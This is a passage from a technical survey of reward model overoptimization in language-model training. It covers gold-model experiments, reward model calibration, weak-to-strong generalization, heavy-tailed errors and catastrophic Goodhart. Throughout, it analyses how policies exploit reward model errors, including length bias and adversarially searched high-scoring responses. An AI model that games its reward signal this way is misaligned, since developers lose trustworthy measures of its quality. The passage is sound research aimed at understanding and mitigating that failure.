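The data limits the policy's gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. As far as anyone can tell, all other responses are worth the average, so choosing them brings no expected gain. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are possible answers to a new prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, or get a gain of zero if none is above average.

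Let Z be the gain from that ideal choice. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so the average of exp(tZ) is at most

1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2).

The 1 accounts for the option of choosing zero. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2 as an upper bound on the average of Z. This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the t that minimizes it gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

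The limit depends only on the number of compared responses, not on how accurate the labels are or how the developer trains the proxy. Even a policy that made perfect use of the comparisons could not exceed it.

Suppose a response to one prompt has probability p = 0.001 of being a possible answer to another. The last column below gives the divergence at which the data become the tighter limit.

| Comparisons (M) | Compared responses relevant to a prompt, at most, on average | Largest average gain | Useful divergence in nats |
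|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6 | 2.0σ | 1.9 |
| 30,000 | 60 | 2.9σ | 4.1 |
| 300,000 | 600 | 3.6σ | 6.4 |
| 3,000,000 | 6,000 | 4.2σ | 8.7 |

With ample divergence, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of about 3.6σ, and 3 million allow only about 4.2σ. If the developer limits the divergence to 2 nats, the gain is at most 2σ in both cases. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of pM. At this value of p, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons justifies about 2.3 more nats.

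They also proved that a policy can come close to the limit. Their construction picks about √(2M) responses (774 for M = 300,000 comparisons) and compares every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. When the divergence and the number of relevant ranked responses are both large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit, even if the labels are noisy.

But this guarantee holds only if p√(2M) is at least 4, which takes at least 8 million comparisons when p = 0.001. With 300,000 comparisons, fewer than one of the 774 ranked responses would be relevant to a typical prompt. The 3.6σ in the table is therefore an upper bound that no policy is guaranteed to approach.

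The theorem also does not explain why the gold score falls. In the construction, the proxy gives every response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. If a policy maximizes such a proxy, allowing it more divergence never lowers the expected gold reward, which levels off. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy must overrate some responses, as a neural network may do when it extrapolates.

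### A test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold model experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold model was NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and drew 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter reference policy. Pairing these responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons, from two prompts.

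They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every training set, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n, and compared four formulas for how this peak grows with M. These are the results for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit:

| Peak gold score grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
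| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between the two logarithmic formulas, whose curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, the predicted formula had an R² between 0.947 and 0.992. Log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, but the predicted formula fitted significantly better for both larger proxies with noiseless labels.

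In the noisy version, the gold model's preferences were sampled using the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The peak still followed roughly the same curve. It also did when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealized version of penalized reinforcement learning, reweighting the 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy scores. They did not train a policy in either case.

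The experiment supports the shape of the curve more than the theory behind it. None of the test responses had appeared in a comparison, so under the theory's assumption that rewards are independent, a proxy could not have told them apart. The proxies improved the gold score because they generalized from features of the text, which the theory represents only indirectly, through p. Aouad and colleagues did not measure p. They fitted the height and steepness of the curve to the results, so the experiment doesn't test the predicted ceiling. They also found that the gold scores were not normally distributed, with a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts they examined.

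The peaks also show the best result someone could get by using the gold score to choose n. A developer with only the proxy score would not know where the peak is.

### Mistakes that the gold model shares

The rise and fall also occurs with human raters. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained policies on comparisons from crowd workers and had crowd workers judge the results. As the proxy score increased, the policies' win rate against an OpenAI model first rose and then fell.

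Dubois and colleagues also tried two simulated raters. One was a pool of 13 language-model annotators, with a quarter of their training labels flipped at random, and it reproduced the decline. The other was GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. It agreed with the crowd workers' majority vote about as often as another person did, yet the experiment with this rater showed no overoptimization. In that experiment, best-of-n with 1,024 draws also did much better than PPO, while in the human experiment PPO had the higher win rate (55% compared with 51%). A stand-in can therefore match people well on individual comparisons and still be misleading about the effects of optimization.

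Dubois and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency of human raters causes part of the decline by degrading the proxy. GPT-4 was far more consistent than either the people or the simulated pool. But inconsistency can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues used labels without random errors and the gold score still fell.

A gold model reveals overoptimization only where its scores differ from the proxy's. If both score the same responses too highly, the gold score keeps rising while the responses get worse. This could easily happen, since the proxy learns from the gold model's labels and both are similar neural networks. Gao and colleagues list such correlations as one reason their results might not carry over to human raters. They also note that raters' choices can differ from what the raters want, as when a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their method measures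 only the gap between the proxy and the labels.

The gold model in the MIT experiment has at least one weakness that optimization could exploit. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who introduced the model in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, tested it on pairs in which one answer was correct and the other contained a deliberate error. It chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer.

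Length is also one of the first things optimization changes. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, picking the best of 16 responses roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. If a gold model gives longer answers higher scores, a proxy trained on its labels will probably do the same. A policy that wrote longer but less accurate answers could then score higher on both models, and the experiment would show an improvement.

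Deliberate searches have turned up more serious errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies to find responses that large reward models overrate. The policies produced many poor responses with high scores, and human judges confirmed that most were worse than ordinary responses. One of the reward models that gave these high scores had 70 billion parameters and served as the gold model elsewhere in the paper.

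The gold model probably made this kind of error even on the riddle about holes and water. It scored the answer about potholes 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. By that measure, going from 10 draws to 30,000 improved the answer, although most people would say it replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

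## Reward models judging unfamiliar and harder material

The gold model in the riddle experiment scored "A pothole" only slightly above "A sponge". If small gaps like this reliably indicated uncertainty, a developer could ignore such preferences or ask a person to check them. That depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers have measured accuracy, and in some cases calibration, on other languages, corrupted text, harder mathematics and preferences collected by different rules. Accuracy usually fell on this material, and confidence often did not fall enough to match.

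### Calibration error for comparisons

A reward model's confidence in a comparison is the probability, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that people prefer the higher-scoring response. It ranges from 50% when the scores are equal to nearly 100% when they are far apart. If a reward model is calibrated, people prefer the higher-scoring response in 80% of the comparisons where its confidence is 80%, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

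Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts the test comparisons into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences:

ECE = sum over bins of (bin's share of comparisons) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Suppose a test has 100 comparisons, which fall into three bins.

| Comparisons | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
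|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% | 22 | 55% | 0 points |
| 40 | 75% | 26 | 65% | 10 points |
| 20 | 95% | 16 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 percentage points. This model is overconfident, but an underconfident one could have the same ECE. Some methods, including conformal ones, give a range for the preference probability instead of a single value. *RewardUQ* (2026) extends the measure to these ranges by penalizing lower limits that are too high and upper limits that are too low.

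A reward model can have a low ECE without being useful. If it gives every response the same score, its confidence is always 50%, a random choice is right half the time, and the ECE is zero. Calibration also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score makes the reward model more confident but keeps the responses in the same order, so best-of-n would still pick the same ones. However, a policy trained with a KL penalty would move further from the reference policy, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, β.

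### Scores that match ranks

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated" in a different sense. It defines a response's calibrated reward as the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting half. If there are no ties, a value of 0.9 means that the response outscores 90% of the reference policy's responses.

Researchers scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, then plotted each response's score against its rank. For most prompts, the points lay far from the straight line that a perfect match between score and rank would produce, by an amount that varied between prompts. A one-point gain in score may therefore move a response ahead of half the alternatives for one prompt but only a few for another.

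This mismatch may not be an error. If 90 of 100 responses are about equally good and 10 are terrible, accurate scores will bunch the 90 together instead of spreading them evenly by rank. A reward model that gives these scores could predict people's choices perfectly and still count as miscalibrated in this sense.

Training on ranks limits the incentive to push scores to extremes. Balashankar and colleagues estimated each rank from 100 reference responses, so a response that outscores all 100 gets the maximum of 1, and a higher score does not increase the reward. At a given divergence, this improved the policy's win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summarization it matched the best existing methods. But the ranks come from the reward model's scores, so they contain the same mistakes. For example, "A pothole" had the highest proxy score among 30,000 answers to the riddle, so it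 would also have had the highest rank.

### Translated and corrupted summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of ECE on unfamiliar text in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a small open reward model on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. They used software to translate the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

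| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries hurt the reward model's performance much more than translating the posts did. Translating the posts even lowered the expected calibration error (ECE). Some of the lost accuracy may come from errors by the translation software, which can turn the better summary into the worse one.

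To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With light corruption of the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Translating the summaries had an effect similar to about 15% corruption. With heavy corruption, confidence fell sharply as well, and calibration became better than on clean text. LeVine and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the original preferences still apply to summaries this corrupted.

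Good calibration on garbled text does little to protect a reward model against optimization. As with the networks whose outputs drifted toward a constant, it means only that the model gave two garbled summaries similar scores. The model may still score garbled summaries as high as ordinary ones, or higher.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from their scores alone:

unfamiliarity = −log(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

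The formula treats text as less familiar the lower the reward model scores it. Given one pair with translated summaries and one without, it rated the translated pair as less familiar about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But if a policy raised its score by exploiting an error in the reward model, its responses would look more familiar as its score rose.

### Overconfidence on harder mathematics

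Some newer reward models are much better calibrated on standard tests. On RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.2% for its best model, which has 32 billion parameters, compared with 26.7% for a baseline of the same size. The calculation grouped scores into three quality levels, so these figures are not comparable with those for the translated summaries.

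Mathematics and other specialized tasks remain difficult for reward models. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers to grade-school math problems overlapped substantially. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a manual check of the errors made by a 27-billion-parameter reward model. The main causes were responses too complex for it to judge, tasks such as counting and pattern matching, and a lack of expert knowledge.

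*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measures how the calibration of process reward models changes with problem difficulty. These models score a solution step by step, and developers often read each score as the probability that a solution continued from that step will end in the right answer. To check this reading, Park and colleagues had six language models continue partial solutions many times and counted how often the answer was right. They used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems similar to the reward models' training data, and problems from AIME, a harder competition.

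| Model writing the solutions | ECE on MATH500 | ECE on AIME | AIME problems solved with one solution | With the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9% | 23.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 28.4% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 15.5% | 40.1% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.8% | 35.5% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 13.1% | 47.6% | 7.8% | 18.3% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 11.0% | 50.8% | 14.1% | 26.7% |

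The scores were mostly too high, and for five of the six models the error grew on the harder problems. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 solutions still improved results for five of the six. There were only 60 AIME problems, so some of these gains amount to one or two problems. Best-of-n can work with inaccurate scores because it only needs them to rank the solutions correctly. If two solutions have true chances of success of 5% and 20%, and the reward model scores them at 60% and 80%, both scores are far too high, but the better solution is still selected.

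Overconfidence matters when a system uses the scores to decide how many solutions to draw. If each solution has a chance p of being right, the number needed for a probability C that at least one is right is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

If each solution has a 14% chance of being correct, it takes 31 solutions to have a 99% chance of getting at least one right. If the reward model estimates that chance at 65% instead, the formula gives only 5 solutions, which have a 53% chance of including a correct one. When Park and colleagues used the uncorrected scores in the formula, the system drew on average little more than one solution per problem, out of 64 allowed, and lost almost all the benefit of drawing several.

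The reward model is overconfident partly because it has no information about which language model will finish the solution, so it gives the same score whether a strong or a weak one takes over. Park and colleagues retrained its output layer on solutions to 500 problems from the MATH training set, and the expected calibration error on AIME fell from 50.8% to 6.9% for R1-Qwen-7B.

The measure itself accounts for part of that improvement. Most attempts on AIME fail, so a reward model that always predicted failure would also have a low ECE. For the weakest language model, which solves 0.4% of the problems, the ECE fell to 0.4%, about what always predicting failure would give.

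### From easy problems to hard ones

The best-known favorable evidence comes from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), in which Sun, Yu and colleagues used a reward model trained on easy mathematics problems to train a policy on harder ones. From levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset, which has five levels of difficulty, they used full solutions with a label for each step. From levels 4 and 5, they used only the questions.

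They first trained a policy with 7 billion parameters to imitate solutions to easy questions, and a process reward model to judge the steps in such solutions. Then they optimized the policy with PPO on questions from all levels. On easy questions, the reward also depended on whether the final answer was correct. On hard questions, the reward model's scores were the only reward.

The resulting policy solved 34.0% of MATH500, compared with 33.0% for the previous best reinforcement learning model, which was trained on data from all levels. The difference is five problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

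| Policy | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Hard problems solved (of 262) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 105 | 39 | 144 |
| PPO on easy questions, rewarding final answers only | 121 | 40 | 161 |
| PPO on all questions, with the reward model | 128 | 42 | 170 |

Only three of the 26 additional problems that the final policy solved were hard. In a second version of the experiment, with different training solutions, the number of hard problems solved rose from 32 to 39. When Sun and colleagues replaced PPO with repeated rounds of DPO on all questions, the policy solved only 28 hard problems, fewer than before reinforcement learning.

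The evidence is stronger when the reward model only helps choose among finished solutions. In weighted voting, each final answer gets the sum of the reward model's scores for all solutions that reach it, and the answer with the highest total wins. This consistently beat a majority vote, and by more on hard problems than on easy ones. With a policy of 34 billion parameters and 1,024 solutions per problem, weighted voting solved 52.5% of MATH500. The best result from a majority vote among 256 solutions, for policies of that size trained on the same levels, was 46.0%.

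Picking the single highest-scoring solution (best-of-n) worked less well than weighted voting, and Sun and colleagues suspect overoptimization is the reason. One overrated solution can make best-of-n choose a wrong answer, but in a vote it has to outweigh all the solutions that agree on another answer.

The approach also worked for programming. A reward model trained only on introductory problems chose from 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter policy for each problem. The chosen programs solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when the policy wrote a single program by taking its most likely token at each step. At competition level, the number of problems solved rose from one to three out of 100.

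Sun and colleagues start from the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A hard problem may take many steps, but most can be steps that also occur in easy problems, such as expanding a bracket. The reward model then has to judge familiar steps in an unfamiliar sequence.

A reward model's mistakes accumulate over a long solution. If it judges each step correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it judges every step correctly in 86% of 5-step solutions but only 63% of 15-step solutions. Some problems are hard because of one step unlike any in the easy problems.

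It is also unclear whether these models check the reasoning at all. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question had little effect on how well reward models judged solutions, while removing reasoning steps or substituting a question that didn't match the solution had a large effect. The paper concludes that the models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it is correct. LeVine and colleagues had seen something similar with summaries, where even completely random posts lowered accuracy less than they expected. A coherent solution built on a false assumption could therefore score well, and the easy training data may never have penalized such solutions.

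### Labels from a weaker model

Sun and colleagues assumed that labels on easy material are reliable. In 2023, OpenAI researchers began another line of research, which assumes that labels are unreliable on both easy and hard material. A small model, the teacher, stands in for human raters who judge less accurately than the system they supervise. The teacher labels comparisons, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. Researchers use the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where the student becomes more accurate than the teacher.

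Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for the source of this ability. They took 471 snapshots from the pretraining of two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, and trained each snapshot into a reward model using labels from a model with about 1 billion. Reward models made from the earliest snapshots did worse than the smaller model that supplied the labels. Those made from later snapshots did better than it, and their accuracy then leveled off.

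This fits the idea that the student already has useful features from pretraining, and the labels only have to show which features people prefer. Random mistakes in the labels then largely cancel out, but systematic ones do not. In Yao and colleagues' simulations, students that trained for too long drifted back toward the teacher's level. Their language-model tests used comparisons from the same datasets as the training, so they tested whether students could overcome bad labels but not how they handled unfamiliar material.

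The teacher may also have to label unfamiliar material, just as human raters may have to judge behavior outside their experience. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones. The student trained on those labels did worse than the teacher for 11 of 19 types of corruption.

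Preference judgments transferred better to unfamiliar material. Jeon and colleagues trained a small teacher model on comparisons about helpfulness and had it label comparisons about harmlessness. They then trained a student policy on those labels with DPO, and GPT-4o judged its responses. The student's win rate was 61.4%, compared with 59.8% for the teacher and 67.0% for a student trained on correct labels. When the teacher had trained on harmlessness, the student's win rate was almost the same, 61.5%, though that student had a third as many comparisons to learn from. Using three teachers and learning how much weight to give each during training raised the win rate to 64.0% when harmlessness was unfamiliar to the teachers.

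*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested student reward models on datasets they had not trained on. It used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and each student's training and test datasets came from the same category. The table shows accuracy for Llama models, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and 8-billion-parameter students. The first three reward models were trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset.

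| Reward model | On HelpSteer3 | On UltraFeedback | On Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Student with the teacher's labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Student with HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| Student trained on the dataset being tested | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the student trained on the teacher's labels did little better than guessing. Training on correct labels from HelpSteer3 raised accuracy only to 61.0%. Across all datasets and both model families, students trained on the teacher's labels scored 6.4 points lower than models trained on the test dataset itself. The change of dataset accounted for 5.2 of these points and the teacher's mistakes for 1.2.

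In Le and colleagues' experiments, changing the dataset mostly lowered the accuracy of teacher and student together, and the student usually kept its lead. By their reported accuracies, students trained in the simplest way beat the teacher in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets, tied in one, and lost one by 0.04 points, while on familiar data they won only 9 of 12. These results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that a student's gain over its teacher on familiar data may not carry over to other datasets. The clearer failures came from more elaborate methods. For example, a method that encourages students to be confident in their own predictions gained 1.2 points on one harmlessness dataset and lost 0.4 on another.

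Some of the lost accuracy reflects differences between the datasets. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The HelpSteer3 labels come from people, while UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4. If two groups of raters prefer different responses, no single reward model can fully match both.

Le and colleagues' method penalizes the student for moving its internal features away from those of the pretrained model. It reduced the average shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points. One student trained this way gained slightly on HelpSteer3 but still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

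### Harder questions and better answers

A translated summary, a solution to a harder problem and an answer better than any rated one are unfamiliar in different ways. Translation changes the form of a response but ideally not its quality. A harder problem changes the question, and the responses may be worse than those in training, as most of the AIME solutions were. A policy that surpasses its examples gives better answers to the same questions. Brown and colleagues checked T-REX's reward on games played better than its demonstrations, but none of these language-model studies trained a reward model on mediocre answers and tested it on excellent answers to the same questions.

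Most of the tests also involve little or no optimization. Le and colleagues' only test with any optimization was picking the best of four responses from UltraFeedback. Their basic student chose the best one 45.2% of the time after training on HelpSteer3 and 53.6% after training on UltraFeedback itself, compared with 25% for random guessing. Choosing among four responses, or even among 64 as Park and colleagues did, typically keeps a policy much closer to the reference policy than reinforcement learning does, so a reward model could do well in both tests and still fail during reinforcement learning.

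Averages over ordinary comparisons can also miss rare errors that matter under optimization. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a feature that makes the reward model overrate it enormously. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and barely affects the ECE. But if best-of-n sampling draws 1,000 responses to a prompt, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the feature, in which case a response with the feature will be selected.

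## Errors among the highest-scoring responses

A rare error that barely affects a reward model's test accuracy can still do great harm when a policy is optimized against the model. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how much each part of the reward model's ranking influences the trained policy. Errors near the top matter far more than errors elsewhere, and their harm depends on which responses get the top scores and how high those scores can go.

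### How the weight shifts to the top

In the theorem, true reward and proxy reward are both ranks among the reference policy's responses, so each is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The proxy may put the responses in the wrong order, but its scores must still be spread evenly over the same range.

Under the penalized objective, the optimized policy multiplies the probability of a response at proxy rank u by exp(u/β) and then rescales. The share of its responses that come from the top fraction c of the proxy's ranking is therefore

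(1 − exp(−c/β)) / (1 − exp(−1/β)).

With β = 0.1, the top tenth of the responses receives about 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. With β = 0.01, the top tenth receives almost all the weight. The order of the responses does not affect the KL divergence, which is 1.3 nats for β = 0.1 and 3.6 nats for β = 0.01.

If g(u) is the true reward of the responses at proxy rank u, the policy's average true reward is

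∫₀¹ g(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du.

A perfect proxy has g(u) = u. If the proxy reverses the order within the top tenth, g(u) = 1.9 − u for u above 0.9, so the response with the highest score has a true reward of only 0.9. The formula gives these averages for five proxies:

| What the proxy gets wrong | True reward at β = 0.1 | True reward at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.99 |
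| Reverses the worst tenth | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reverses the top tenth | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Reverses everything except the top tenth | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Swaps the best and worst tenths | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Reversing the ranking of the top tenth of responses lowers the true reward only slightly at β = 0.1, because the policy still spreads its probability across that tenth. At β = 0.01, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, which now have the lowest true reward in that tenth. As β shrinks, the true reward peaks at about 0.925 and then declines toward 0.90.

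When the proxy makes errors only on the best tenth of responses, the loss can never exceed 0.1. The proxy scores the other 90% correctly, so they fill every rank below 0.9. Because the scores must stay evenly spread, the best responses can only trade places within the ranks from 0.9 to 1. Swapping the scores of the best and worst tenths does far more damage because the worst responses then get the top scores.

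Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide training. The fourth row supports this for β = 0.01 but not for β = 0.1, where more than a third of the weight falls outside the top tenth.

The part of the ranking that matters can also be much smaller than a tenth. When β is small, the top fraction β of the ranking receives 63% of the weight. A policy 10 nats from the reference policy, a typical distance for reinforcement learning on summaries, has a β of about 1/60,000, so most of its responses come from the top 1 in 60,000. A test on the top tenth would reveal little about them.

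Plain accuracy on test comparisons counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, although some errors are harmless and some even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested measures of accuracy that account for the harm of each error. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures were usually better than plain accuracy at predicting a policy's performance after training, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

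### Errors without an upper limit

A reward model's raw scores have no upper limit, unlike ranks, which stop at 1. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when a few responses have enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty can control the error.

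Errors among the highest-scoring responses depend on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a, as t⁻³ does. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies reach any average score at any divergence above zero, however small. To construct one, choose a high threshold t and raise the chance of a score above t to c/t. These responses all score more than t, so the average rises by roughly c or more. The divergence is approximately

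(c/t) × log((c/t) / original chance of exceeding t).

If the original chance is t⁻³, the logarithm grows more slowly than c/t shrinks as t rises, so the divergence goes to zero. If it is exp(−t), the logarithm grows about as fast as t, so the divergence stays close to c. The table uses c = 10.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | Divergence if the original chance is t⁻³ | Divergence if it is exp(−t) |
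|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, c can also grow slowly with t, so that the average score rises without limit while the divergence still goes to zero.

The policy in the last row differs from the reference policy about once in a million responses. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a rare change can't noticeably improve its average. The proxy reward can then be arbitrarily high while the true reward is no better than before training, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The result doesn't depend on how the errors relate to the true reward.

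The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty coefficient will more likely increase both the proxy reward and the divergence, and may increase the true reward too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a set level, because the policy could then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme and sacrificing ordinary quality to stay within the limit. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but the theory applies approximately if they follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

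### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which optimization succeeds. If the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty.

The exact solution of the penalized objective shows why. The policy multiplies each response's probability by

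exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β).

Because X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of V. For a given β, the policy gains as much true reward as it would with a perfect proxy, and the error only adds to the divergence. If V and X both follow a standard normal distribution, the average true reward at a divergence of 10 nats is about 3.2, compared with 4.5 without the error.

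Independence is a strong assumption, and without it, true reward can stop improving even if the errors average zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true reward V has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact when V is below −1 or above 1, and in between it has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4. Suppose a system keeps only responses that score at least 6. A response with V above 1 passes only if V is at least 6, which happens about once in a billion responses. Responses with V between −1 and 1 that pass because of a large positive error are more than a million times as common. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the responses with errors, selection favors those with V near 1.

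They attribute the gold score's fall in language-model experiments to this kind of dependence. The reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, and light-tailed errors would not have caused the fall if they were independent.

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were roughly normally distributed. The shape of the distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was unclear.

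They also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. A policy that wrote the best of these sequences 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the Llama model would diverge from it by 13.35 nats, but its average score would rise by only about 0.026. The sequence was far too improbable and scored far too low to produce catastrophic Goodhart.

These measurements do not rule out different behavior at more extreme scores. A sample of 16,000 texts will usually contain none from the top 1 in 60,000, where a policy 10 nats away would concentrate. Each of the Llama texts also began with five random tokens instead of a real prompt. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and that light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

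The distribution of scores also varies between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated its shape near the top for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found large differences. The paper uses "heavy tail" in a different sense, for prompts where many responses score close to a fixed maximum. Even so, because the shape varies, scores pooled across prompts may look normal while those for some individual prompts do not.

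In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially. They raised the absolute value of each proxy score to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, scores of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561. This changes neither the order of the responses nor the reward model's accuracy. When they trained a policy on the transformed scores with the usual KL penalty, the policy's score under a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

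Replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes a policy more heavily for making any response many times more likely, made the score much more stable. In the t⁻³ example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 grows from 11.5 to 20.7 nats as the threshold rises from 1,000 to 10 million, while the KL divergence shrinks almost to zero. The Rényi penalty therefore still applies to a policy with rare but extreme exploits.

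### Rubrics refined with strong answers

A reward model needs examples of the best responses to score them accurately, but a policy rarely produces any before training. The experiments in *Chasing the Tail* therefore used responses from stronger models. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model benefited little from them. On health questions, a policy won 26.8% of comparisons when its reward model had trained on the policy's own responses, but only 22.4% when the reward model had trained on responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

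Rubrics made better use of the strong responses. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. A language model, called the judge, checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a blood clot behind the eyes, and the initial rubric gave each 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 compared the two and added criteria that distinguished them, including one requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Under the new rubric, the responses scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

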